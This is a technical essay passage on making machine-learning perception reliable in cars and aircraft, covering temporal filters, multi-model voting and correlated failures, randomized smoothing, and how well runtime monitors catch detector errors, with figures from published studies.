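Cima and colleagues distinguish two situations in which a model makes a large error in one frame. In the first, the image hits an isolated weak spot of the model, and changing a single pixel might be enough to get an adequate output. The next frame is slightly different, so another large error is no more likely than usual. In the second, the image lies in a region where the model had little training data or the task is intrinsically harder. The next frame probably lies in the same region, so the errors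 come in runs and violate the filter's assumptions.

Developers therefore have to show that there are no significant errors of the second kind. Cima and colleagues suggest measuring the average error separately in many parts of the input space, which could reveal a weakness at dusk, for example. For confidentiality reasons, the public version of their report omits the analysis of how Daedalean's aircraft detector works with its tracker.

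The argument that errors cancel out applies most directly to numerical errors, such as a bounding box that is slightly too far left in one frame and too far right in the next. A missed pedestrian has no opposite error that could cancel it in a later output, so the filter can only fill the gap from earlier detections.

### How long misses last

Both kinds of miss occur in practice. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, ran two detectors of the time on 73 videos and looked for objects that were missed in one frame but detected in the frames before and after. This happened in a few percent of about 8,000 frames. Between 60 and 70% of these misses had a visible cause, such as motion blur or something blocking the object. Another 20 to 30% came from the detectors' design. These detectors compare the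 image with a grid of template boxes, and an object's score could drop when the best-fitting template changed. Better training removed most of these misses. The study selected only brief misses, so it doesn't measure how common long ones are.

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, found much longer runs of misses. They ran a laser-based research detector on 1.4 hours of driving, or 25,200 frames at five per second, and counted the misses that could have led to a collision with serious injuries. There were three, lasting 17 frames in total, or more than a second each on average. This would correspond to a miss repeating in the next frame about 82% of the time. The runs are clearly not a coincidence, because if the 17 missed frames had been scattered at random, there would have been only about a 1% chance of any two being next to each other. However, three events are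 too few for a reliable rate, and Oboril and colleagues expect a real car with several kinds of sensor to do much better.

They also point out that the usual error rate doesn't reflect how long errors last. Some newer work measures this directly. For example, *Following the Flow* (2026), a paper on detecting small objects, reports the longest run of missed detections as a share of the time the object is present.

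When one car follows another, the length of the gaps in detection matters more than the error rate. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, connected the driving software Apollo to a simulator and made the car ahead disappear from its perception at random. They varied the share of frames with a detection and the length of the gaps. Detecting the car in more frames reduced collisions only up to about 75% of frames. The length of the longest gap had a much stronger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

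Frequent short interruptions were dangerous in another test, which Piazzoni and colleagues based on a fatal accident in March 2018. A pedestrian walked across the car's path. The model detected him in every frame, but the tracker repeatedly failed to link one detection to the next and treated him as a new object. When this happened in about half of the frames, the software could not estimate his speed, did not predict that he would step in front of the car, and did not brake.

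### Estimating the error that remains

Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IESE use an uncertainty wrapper to judge how reliable the combined output is if successive errors are neither independent nor identical. The wrapper is a separate program that estimates the probability that the model's current output is wrong. It sorts situations into groups by conditions such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and uses test data to calculate an upper limit on the error rate in each group.

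*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extends this to a series of images. A model classifies traffic signs as a car approaches them, and a filter passes on the class that the model has output most often so far. The wrapper also takes into account how many earlier outputs agree with this result, how certain they were, how many different classes occurred and how long the series is.

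In a test on series of ten images, the model alone misclassified 7.89% of the images. The majority vote reduced this to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% at the tenth image. That is a useful gain from a very simple filter, but a vote among ten outputs would have been wrong at most about 0.06% of the time if the errors had been independent. Groß and colleagues attribute the dependence to conditions that stay the same or change slowly, such as fog. The error rates come from a small 2023 network and are weak evidence about current models, but fog still affects a whole series of images.

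They also compared ways of combining the individual error estimates. Multiplying them, which would be correct for independent errors, made the system highly overconfident. Taking the highest estimate was safe but too pessimistic to be very useful. The new wrapper was the most accurate and showed no measurable overconfidence. In 65.9% of cases it could guarantee an error probability of at most 0.72%, with 99.9% statistical confidence.

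This guarantee holds only for conditions like those in the test data. Groß and colleagues added the bad weather to the images artificially, using realistic combinations from historical weather records. The best guarantee, 0.72%, is also far from the levels that safety targets require, so the wrapper is more useful for signalling when the car should drive cautiously than for proving that an output is right.

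### The price is delay

A filter that waits for three detections in a row confirms a pedestrian at least 0.2 seconds after the first one. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.8 metres in that time. If braking at 8 m/s² from the first detection would have stopped the car just short of the pedestrian, the delay means it hits them at about 24 km/h. A filter that requires six detections in twelve outputs takes at least half a second, which raises the collision speed to about 38 km/h.

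The available time should therefore determine the filter. In Pai's example, the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots and has to detect the sign from 85 metres away. The pilot's three-second reaction time and the braking distance take up about 66 metres, which leaves roughly 1.2 seconds to collect and count images. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) uses similar reasoning to decide which detection errors last long enough to matter. It takes half a second as the critical reaction time, or 15 frames at 30 per second, and counts an error as persistent if it appears in at least ten of those frames.

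Software for recorded video can avoid much of this trade-off by using later frames. The method in *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) fills a gap in an object's detections once the object has reappeared, and deletes any object that lasted for fewer than five frames. A car has to act before later frames show whether an object will reappear or last.

A gap in detection can also delay braking after the gap ends. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated motorway driving in which the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as newly detected. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and the car crashed in 27.3% of runs. Keeping the vehicle in the tracker's memory could have shortened this delay. This is a reason for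 a tracker to be strict about accepting new objects but slow to delete one that the model has detected many times.

How strict the filter needs to be at the start depends on how much harm a brief phantom does. Oboril and colleagues calculate that, in the German motorway traffic they studied, a false alarm has to cause hard braking for more than a second before it has noticeable consequences. A full second of hard braking leads to a severe collision only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 metres away at 130 km/h. If the car releases the brakes as soon as a phantom disappears, it can react to the first or second detection, so it loses less time when the pedestrian is real.

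## Does voting among several models reduce failures?

A temporal filter cannot find a pedestrian the model never detects, but a second model may detect him in the same frame. Suppose the car runs three separately trained models on each camera image, and a voter reports a pedestrian if at least two of them do. As before, each encounter counts as one occasion with one output per model, and each model misses the pedestrian with probability p.

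The vote fails if exactly two models miss him or if all three do. There are three possible pairs, so if the misses are independent:

P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If three models each miss with probability 0.01, and their misses are independent, a majority vote fails with a probability of about 0.0003, 34 times lower than for one model. Suppose instead that all three models share a tenth of their misses, perhaps because they all have trouble with dark clothing. Voting cannot correct these shared misses, which have a probability of 0.001. The remaining independent misses add about 0.00024, so the vote fails with a probability of about 0.0012, only eight times lower than for one model.

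| Models voting | Failure probability, independent misses | Failure probability, a tenth of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |

Voting among three models is 30 times more reliable than using one if their misses are independent, but it removes only about a fifth of the failures if the models share a tenth of their misses. More generally, if the models share a fraction β of their misses, voting can make the car at most 1/β times safer.

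*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures the benefit of voting as a share of the gain that independent failures would give. By this measure, the three models with shared misses achieve 90% of that gain. But the car fails four times as often as it would if the models failed independently, so the ratio of failure probabilities is more informative for safety.

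Voting also increases the failure rate when each model is wrong more than half the time. If each model independently misses 60% of pedestrians in fog, a two-out-of-three vote misses about 65%.

The car could instead brake if any of the three models detects a pedestrian. If the models' misses were independent, this rule would fail once in a million encounters, but the misses they share would still keep the failure probability at 0.001. The car would also brake for every model's false detections, of which there could be up to three times as many as with one model.

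### Why separate versions fail together

Long before engineers combined learned models, they combined ordinary programs that separate teams had written to the same specification, a practice called N-version programming. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why such programs tend to fail on the same inputs even if the teams never communicate.

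In their model, each input x has a difficulty θ(x), which is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. The average of θ over all inputs is the failure probability p of a typical version. On any particular input, two separately developed versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

A variance is never negative, so the versions fail together at least as often as independent ones would. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

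The earlier example with day and dusk shows how large the effect can be. Each model misses 0.2% of pedestrians by day and 8.2% at dusk, and a tenth of encounters happen at dusk, so the average is 1%. A two-out-of-three vote misses about 0.001% by day and 1.9% at dusk. Its overall failure probability is 0.19%, about six times what it would be if the models' misses were independent, and more than 99% of the remaining failures happen at dusk. This calculation assumes that the models fail independently within each condition, which is still optimistic because some pedestrians at dusk are harder to see than others.

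*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that this variance is hard to estimate, so the theory rarely gives a number for a particular system.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that developers build by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, because an input that is hard for one may be easy for another. The variance then becomes a covariance, as in Rushby's formula for two channels:

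P(both fail) = p_A·p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Littlewood points out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that such a system could therefore, in theory, do better than one with independent failures.

For example, suppose the car also has a thermal camera, which detects warm bodies well at dusk but less well against sun-heated asphalt. Its model misses 1.1% of pedestrians by day and 0.1% at dusk, again averaging 1%. The ordinary camera's model and the thermal camera's model miss the same pedestrian in 28 of a million encounters. The figure would be 100 if their misses were independent, and it is 676 for two models that both use the ordinary camera. Changing the sensor changes which situations are difficult, whereas retraining a similar network on the same images may not.

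### Programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million further tests and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

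Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and programmers from both universities made the same mistakes. For example, a program can determine whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot to check for 180. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The program written by the group's most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other programs.

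Proponents of N-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson describe it as a test of one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. They had concluded that voting may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would not greatly reduce the faults that cause programs to fail together.

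Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tested 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In the million further tests, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs computed the circle through three points, although the specification required the smallest circle containing them. The two circles differ when the points form an obtuse triangle. This error occurred in all three programming languages and in programs from several agents.

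Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to an average of 131 for two-out-of-three votes across all 17,296 possible trios. But one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, that average would be 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program. No trio failed more than 419 times. Voting therefore seems to protect well against accidentally choosing a poor program, but much less well against a mistake that good programs share.

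In their review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that diversity increases reliability somewhat, but no agreement about how much. The question is even harder at very low failure rates, where Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently. For example, if two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs, independence implies one joint failure in ten billion runs, and nobody can run enough tests to confirm that.

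### Experiments with learned models

Learned models can also fail together because developers often train them on the same data. Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, trained three very different kinds of model to read handwritten digits: a neural network, a support vector machine and a random forest. The best one was right on 98.91% of the 10,000 test images, and at least one of the three was right on 99.34%. All three were therefore wrong on 66 images, or 61% of the best model's 109 errors, compared with the tenth assumed above. No voting rule could have halved the best model's errors.

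Machida also found that a majority vote among three models does not always beat the best of them, because two weaker models can outvote it when it is right. Voting makes fewer errors than the best model only if the other two correct its mistakes more often than they outvote its right answers. Engineers should check this before adding two weaker models to a good one.

If the car needs only one of two outputs to be right, it fails when both are wrong. Machida (2019), in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, gives formulas for this case with two parameters. One is α, the share of the better model's errors that the second model repeats on the same image. The other is β (used differently here than above), the chance that a model which is wrong on one image is also wrong on a second image of the same scene. If each model has error probability f, the probability that both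 outputs are wrong is:

- α·f for two models with the same image
- β·f for one model with two images, for example from two cameras
- f·[(β − f)·α + f] for two models with an image each

With f = 0.01, α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the three results are 0.005, 0.004 and 0.002. These values of α and β are only illustrative, but they show that using different models and using different images can each reduce the failure probability.

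Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, required two networks to agree when classifying handwritten digits. Alone, the networks were wrong on 0.42% and 0.49% of the images. They gave the same wrong digit on 0.21%, about a hundred times more often than if their errors were independent, and disagreed on another 0.46%. Requiring agreement roughly halved the share of wrong outputs, but the system needed a fallback about twice as often as it gave a wrong answer.

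*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the running example. Nagao and Machida drove a simulated car through a town and ran several object detectors on 2,000 images. The first detector got 19% of objects wrong, counting both missed and phantom ones. After they added four detectors of different designs, the share that all five got wrong was only 4%. An ideal voter could therefore have removed most of the errors.

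The actual voters did much worse, because knowing which of five outputs is right is harder than having the right answer somewhere among them. Nagao and Machida used mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and false detections. The best single detector scored 0.588. A vote that kept objects reported by at least half of the detectors scored 0.609 with four detectors but only 0.559 with five. When all five had to agree, the score was 0.410.

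The choice of detectors also mattered. Two detectors from the YOLO family were both wrong about roughly 15% of objects. FCOS and SSD, which differ in design, were both wrong about only 7%, even though SSD had the lowest score of the five detectors when used alone. A weaker detector can therefore be the better one to add if it makes different errors.

### Better models agree more on wrong answers

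The result of a vote also depends on whether the models that are wrong give the same wrong answer. If three models each give a different wrong answer, the voter detects no majority and can trigger the fallback. If two of them give the same wrong answer, the voter outputs it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions, they compared 71 models in pairs. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

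Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. If this holds for other kinds of models, replacing three models with better ones would lower p, but a vote could correct a smaller share of the remaining errors. Kim and colleagues' figures exclude cases in which only one model is wrong, so they don't directly give the failure rate of a vote.

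*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

### A million steps without an error

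Voting has also worked extremely well. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. They used 20 discs, for which the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have counted as failure. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, chose every move, and none was wrong.

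The system asked the model for each move separately, giving it only the current position, the previous move and a fixed strategy. It kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If p is the chance that a single answer is wrong, and all the wrong answers are the same (the worst case), then:

P(wrong answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If errors are independent and each vote is wrong with a small probability p, requiring the winning answer to lead by k votes reduces the probability of a wrong result to about p^k. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is wrong, roughly the error rate that Meyerson and colleagues report for short responses. Without voting, there is practically no chance of completing their million-step puzzle correctly. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three, which they used, raises it to 99.9%.

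An ordinary two-out-of-three vote would have only a 4% chance of success, although it needs almost as many answers. The ahead-by-three rule also needs just three answers if they all agree, which happens 99.7% of the time at this error rate. It needs more only when the answers disagree, which is when an error is most likely.

Voting works only if errors in repeated answers are nearly independent. A language model can choose its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. When Meyerson and colleagues asked a model about each of 10,000 moves twice, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, they also discarded responses that were too long or had the wrong format. About one in ten of the overlong responses was wrong, and discarding both kinds of response reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

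The task also suited voting because every step was small, had one exact answer and was well within the model's ability. There was no deadline, which mattered because one move needed 18 rounds of voting. If the model had preferred a wrong move at even one step, voting would have made the error more likely. For example, if a model picks the same wrong move 60% of the time, that move wins the vote 77% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three, and requiring a larger lead makes this worse.

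Repeatable errors of this kind do occur. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) applied three-way votes to the individual operations of a long checksum calculation. Voting suppressed occasional slips, but the model's characteristic error was to compute a sum correctly and then subtract the wrong multiple of 2³². Asking a model again does not help if it tends to make the same mistake on the same numbers.

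The car's detector is an extreme case because it always gives the same output for the same image. Engineers have to change the image to get different answers from one detector. The detector also has about a tenth of a second to process each frame.

### Voting over noisy copies of one image

Even small changes to an input can turn a wrong answer into a right one. In Machida's digit experiment, altered copies of the images raised the share of images with at least one right answer to 99.58%. Doran and Reif took 11 images of the digit 8 that their network had misread and rotated them step by step. The network read every image correctly at some angles, and read ten of them correctly at about 340 degrees. But in operation nobody would know which angle gave the correct reading.

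Randomized smoothing turns this idea into a method with a proved guarantee. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel value, runs the model on each copy and outputs the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the model gives one answer on a share P of all possible noisy copies, and P is more than half, then the majority answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

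R = σ·Φ⁻¹(P)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values. A change of size d to the image moves all the noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the share of copies with the winning answer from P to Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − d/σ), which reaches one half when d = R.

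Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the model answers "pedestrian" on 99% of the noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so R is 0.58. No change smaller than this can alter the answer, even one an attacker designs for this model.

The radius is small in practice. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a change of 0.58 spread evenly over them alters each by less than half a brightness step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. Fog, dusk or a dirty lens changes an image by far more than the radius.

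The system also has to estimate P from a limited number of copies. If it runs the model on 1,000 copies and the model gives the same output for all of them, P is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62. At ten frames per second, this requires 10,000 runs of the model every second. The model also has to handle the added noise, which usually means training it on noisy images and makes it somewhat less accurate on clean ones.

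Smoothing guarantees that small changes to the image won't change the answer, which is useful only if the answer is right. It suits the isolated weak spots that Cima and colleagues describe, because most of the noisy copies fall outside the weak spot and the majority vote is then correct. But if the model misses the man in the dark coat in nearly all of the noisy copies, smoothing guarantees that the system will still miss him after small changes to the image.

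### When outputs are not yes or no

A pedestrian detector outputs boxes, and two models rarely draw exactly the same one, so a voter can't just count identical answers. Nagao and Machida's voter groups two boxes if they have the same label and the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover together.

If two boxes of the same size are offset horizontally, they pass this test only if the shift is at most a third of their width. For a distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide, that is four pixels. If the shift is larger, the voter treats the boxes as two objects with one vote each. A rule that requires two votes then discards both, even though both models detected the pedestrian.

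Matching detections is harder with several cameras. Nagao and Machida also ran one detector on images from five cameras mounted up to 60 cm from the car's centre line. With more cameras, more objects had at least one correct detection, but the score of the combined output fell from 0.522 to 0.387, even with the rule that kept every detection. The test compared all boxes with the objects' positions in the central camera's image, so boxes from the other cameras were often in the wrong place. A real voter would first have to convert all detections to positions on the road, which adds further errors.

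For a single number, such as the distance to a pedestrian, the voter can take the median. If three models report 19, 20 and 45 metres, the median is 20, whereas the average would be 28. With two channels, the voter can only compare their outputs and reject them if they differ too much. Knight and Leveson describe such a system for the slats and flaps on the wings of the Airbus A310. If the outputs of its two programs differ by more than a threshold for longer than a set time, the system disconnects, and backup procedures allow the aircraft to land safely.

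The threshold has to allow for harmless differences. In an experiment before Knight and Leveson's, programs that did the same calculation in different orders produced slightly different results, so some of them appeared to have failed.

If the models give confidence scores, the voter can also combine these. Suppose three models put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.45, 0.4 and 0.95. Only one score is above 0.5, so a majority vote finds nobody, but the average of 0.6 indicates a pedestrian. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) compares such rules for traffic signs, including some that weight the models by a safety measure. Adding the scores of Doran and Reif's two networks raised accuracy slightly, from 99.58% for the better network alone to 99.63%. However, the sum always produces an answer, so the system loses the warning that disagreement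 between the networks would have given. Averaging also requires scores to mean the same thing in every model, and one overconfident model can decide the result.

The voter is a single point of failure, because the car receives only its output. The reliability formula in *Pattern-based Modeling of High-Performance Computing Resilience* (2017) includes the probability that the voter fails to select the correct result when at least two versions are right. The two correct boxes that didn't overlap enough are an example. If the voter fails this way in one of every 1,000 encounters, the failure probability of three independent models rises from 0.0003 to 0.0013, about the same as if they shared a tenth of their misses.

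Engineers can run copies of the voter on separate processors, which protects against a broken chip but not a bad matching rule that every copy shares. Damage to the models is easier to repair. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025) studies systems that restore their models during operation, so that healthy ones stay in the majority despite persistent faults or attacks. Restoring a model does not correct errors it learned in training. If all the models use one camera, mud on the lens also affects every vote.

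## How many of a model's errors do runtime monitors catch?

Unlike a voter, which needs several models, a runtime monitor checks the output of a single model, usually with a much simpler calculation than the model's own. Monitors catch anywhere from almost none to nearly all of a model's errors, and even the same monitor can vary this much depending on the model and the data.

### How monitors decide

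Most classifiers compute a score for each possible answer and scale the scores so that they add up to 1. The simplest monitor rejects an output if its highest score is below a threshold, such as 0.8. This takes almost no computing time, but neural networks often give wrong answers high scores. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that the raw scores therefore cannot be used to detect failures.

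Other monitors use values computed inside the model. A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called features. A distance monitor compares a new image's features with those of the training images and raises an alarm if they are far apart. The distance is often measured in standard deviations. For example, two features might both average 5 on training images of pedestrians, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A value of 6 would then be unremarkable for the first feature but ten standard deviations from the average for the second.

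Box abstraction is cruder and faster. The monitor stores only each feature's lowest and highest values in training. These ranges form a rectangle for two features and a many-dimensional box for hundreds. Engineers usually sort the training examples into groups and give each group its own box, because one large box would include many combinations of values that never occurred in training. The monitor rejects a detection whose features lie outside every box.

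Consistency rules need no access to the model's features. They include the plausibility checks described earlier and continuity rules, which test whether an object continues sensibly from frame to frame. For example, it is suspicious if a box appears, vanishes and reappears within three frames, or if an object's label changes from pedestrian to cyclist. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers have to write such rules for each application. Unlike a monitor that inspects the features of each detected box, continuity rules can reveal some pedestrians the model missed.

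### A test on runway images

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a small object detector that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. Each test image showed one runway. They counted an output as wrong if the detector missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or drew a box whose overlap with the correct box was less than 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images, or about 447.

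One monitor compared the aircraft's position and orientation with the limits of a normal approach, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway. Another compared four properties of the image, including its brightness and number of edges, with their usual ranges in training. Both act before the model runs, so only the third monitor is strictly post-processing. It applied box abstraction to features from the layer just before the output, using boxes built only from correct detections.

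To compare the monitors, they used the three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* in a simplified form that treats every wrong output as equally dangerous:

- Safety gain is the share of all images on which the model was wrong and the monitor rejected the output.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the model was wrong and the monitor accepted the output.
- Availability cost is the share on which the model was right and the monitor rejected the output.

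In the symbols used earlier for the whole system's failure probability, these are p·c, p(1 − c) and (1 − p)·a. Safety gain and residual hazard therefore add up to p, the model's original error rate. Unlike the full version described earlier, this simplified safety gain cannot be negative, so it would not reveal a monitor that does more harm than good.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of errors caught | Share of correct outputs rejected |
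|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aircraft position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19% |
| Model's own features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 39% |

The last two columns, calculated from the others, give coverage and the false-alarm rate. They show that the two monitors that act before the model were hardly better than chance. The position monitor rejected about a fifth of all images and caught about 102 errors, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 92. The monitor of the model's own features caught about 88 errors, compared with 47 for random rejection, so it recognised some errors but missed four out of five.

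Together, the three monitors roughly halved the residual hazard, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so. Of the outputs they accepted, 17.7% were wrong, compared with 20.2% without monitors. The system was safer mainly because it used the model less often. This may be acceptable if a safe fallback is always available, such as another navigation system that can guide the aircraft just as well. But an aircraft with such a system might not need the camera model.

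Dario and colleagues see the combined gain as evidence that the monitors complement each other. If each monitor had caught errors independently of the others, the three together would have caught about 51%, so the actual 48% shows only that the monitors overlap little. The researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate their framework, and better ones may catch more. They conclude that availability with these monitors is still too low for safety-critical systems.

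### Noise, fog and blur

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images with five kinds of disturbance at three levels of severity. The detector made more errors in all fifteen conditions. The table shows five of these conditions. The shares are again calculated from the published results.

| Condition | Outputs that are wrong | Feature monitor: errors caught | Feature monitor: correct outputs rejected | Image monitor: errors caught | Image monitor: correct outputs rejected |
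|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe brightness | 61% | 34% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Severe fog | 29% | 27% | 13% | 96% | 94% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 18% | 16% | 22% |
| Severe defocus | 62% | 21% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Severe noise | 82% | 6% | 46% | 100% | 100% |

The feature monitor still caught about a fifth of the errors in most conditions, but the detector made so many more errors that far more went uncaught than before. Under severe noise, the monitor caught only 6% of the errors while rejecting 46% of the correct outputs, which is much worse than rejecting outputs at random. Dario and colleagues explain that a disturbance that affects the model also affects a monitor that relies on the model's features. Another likely reason is that the detector often found no runway in the noisy images, so the monitor had no detection features to check.

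The image monitor reduced residual hazard to zero in six of the fifteen conditions, but in those conditions it rejected practically every image. This is sensible when the camera has become useless, and Dario and colleagues consider it acceptable because such disturbances are rare. But it doesn't show that the monitor can tell which outputs are wrong. Under medium frosted-glass blur, which hardly changed the properties it measured, the monitor rejected a larger share of the correct outputs than of the wrong ones.

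### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Much research on monitors measures how well they recognise out-of-distribution inputs, on the assumption that a model works well on familiar inputs and badly on others. Guérin and colleagues argue that neither part of this assumption always holds. A model may handle an unusual input correctly, so rejecting it would be a false alarm. Models also make errors on familiar inputs, and even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would miss those errors.

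They also point out that nobody can say exactly when an input becomes unusual. When they brightened a set of small photographs in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. If images from the first step already count as unusual, a perfect detector of unusual inputs rejects about four correct outputs for every wrong one at that step.

Suppose that 1% of the images in operation are brightened by this first step and the rest are like the originals. Of 10,000 images, the network misclassifies about 624 ordinary ones and 20 brightened ones. A monitor that flags every brightened image and no others would catch 3% of these errors. Even if the network misclassified brightened images as often as those in the last step, the monitor would catch only 9%. Unusual inputs may still deserve special attention if errors on them are more dangerous, but the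 monitor's perfect score is little guide to how many errors remain.

Guérin and colleagues checked the argument with six monitors, two network designs and 27 sets of unusual images. They found that very good results at recognising unusual inputs can give a false impression of safety and do not identify the monitor that detects errors best. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, therefore judges monitors by how well they separate wrong outputs from correct ones, wherever the inputs come from. Ferreira and colleagues stress that test data must still include the unusual situations that a safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may detect errors well in some of them and badly in others. One of their examples is a pedestrian detector trained in summer that encounters people in winter clothes.

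Monitors that use the model's features do not reliably detect unusual inputs either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) explains that such a monitor tests whether an input produces unusual features, not whether the input itself is unusual. A new object may differ from familiar ones only in ways that the model has learned to ignore, in which case no threshold will separate them.

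*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a model has found what it needs for its task. The researchers trained a network to locate the corners of a runway and broke its features down into 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as "content" if it behaved the same way in images from four different sources, as a runway edge should, and as "style" if it depended on the source, as colour or haze might. The monitor uses only 34 of the patterns, 78% of them content, and rejects an image if it finds too little of what the task requires.

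On an artificial dataset, this monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96. Given one random image that it should accept and one that it should reject, it therefore rates the second as more suspicious 96% of the time. That is a good result, but AUROC is not tied to a particular threshold, so it does not determine coverage. Suppose the suspicion scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. Coverage would then be 66% at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 27% at a rate of 0.1%. It would be about 6% at one false alarm in 42,000 frames, the rate that was enough to cancel the whole benefit of the emergency-stop check considered earlier.

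### Classifiers that abstain

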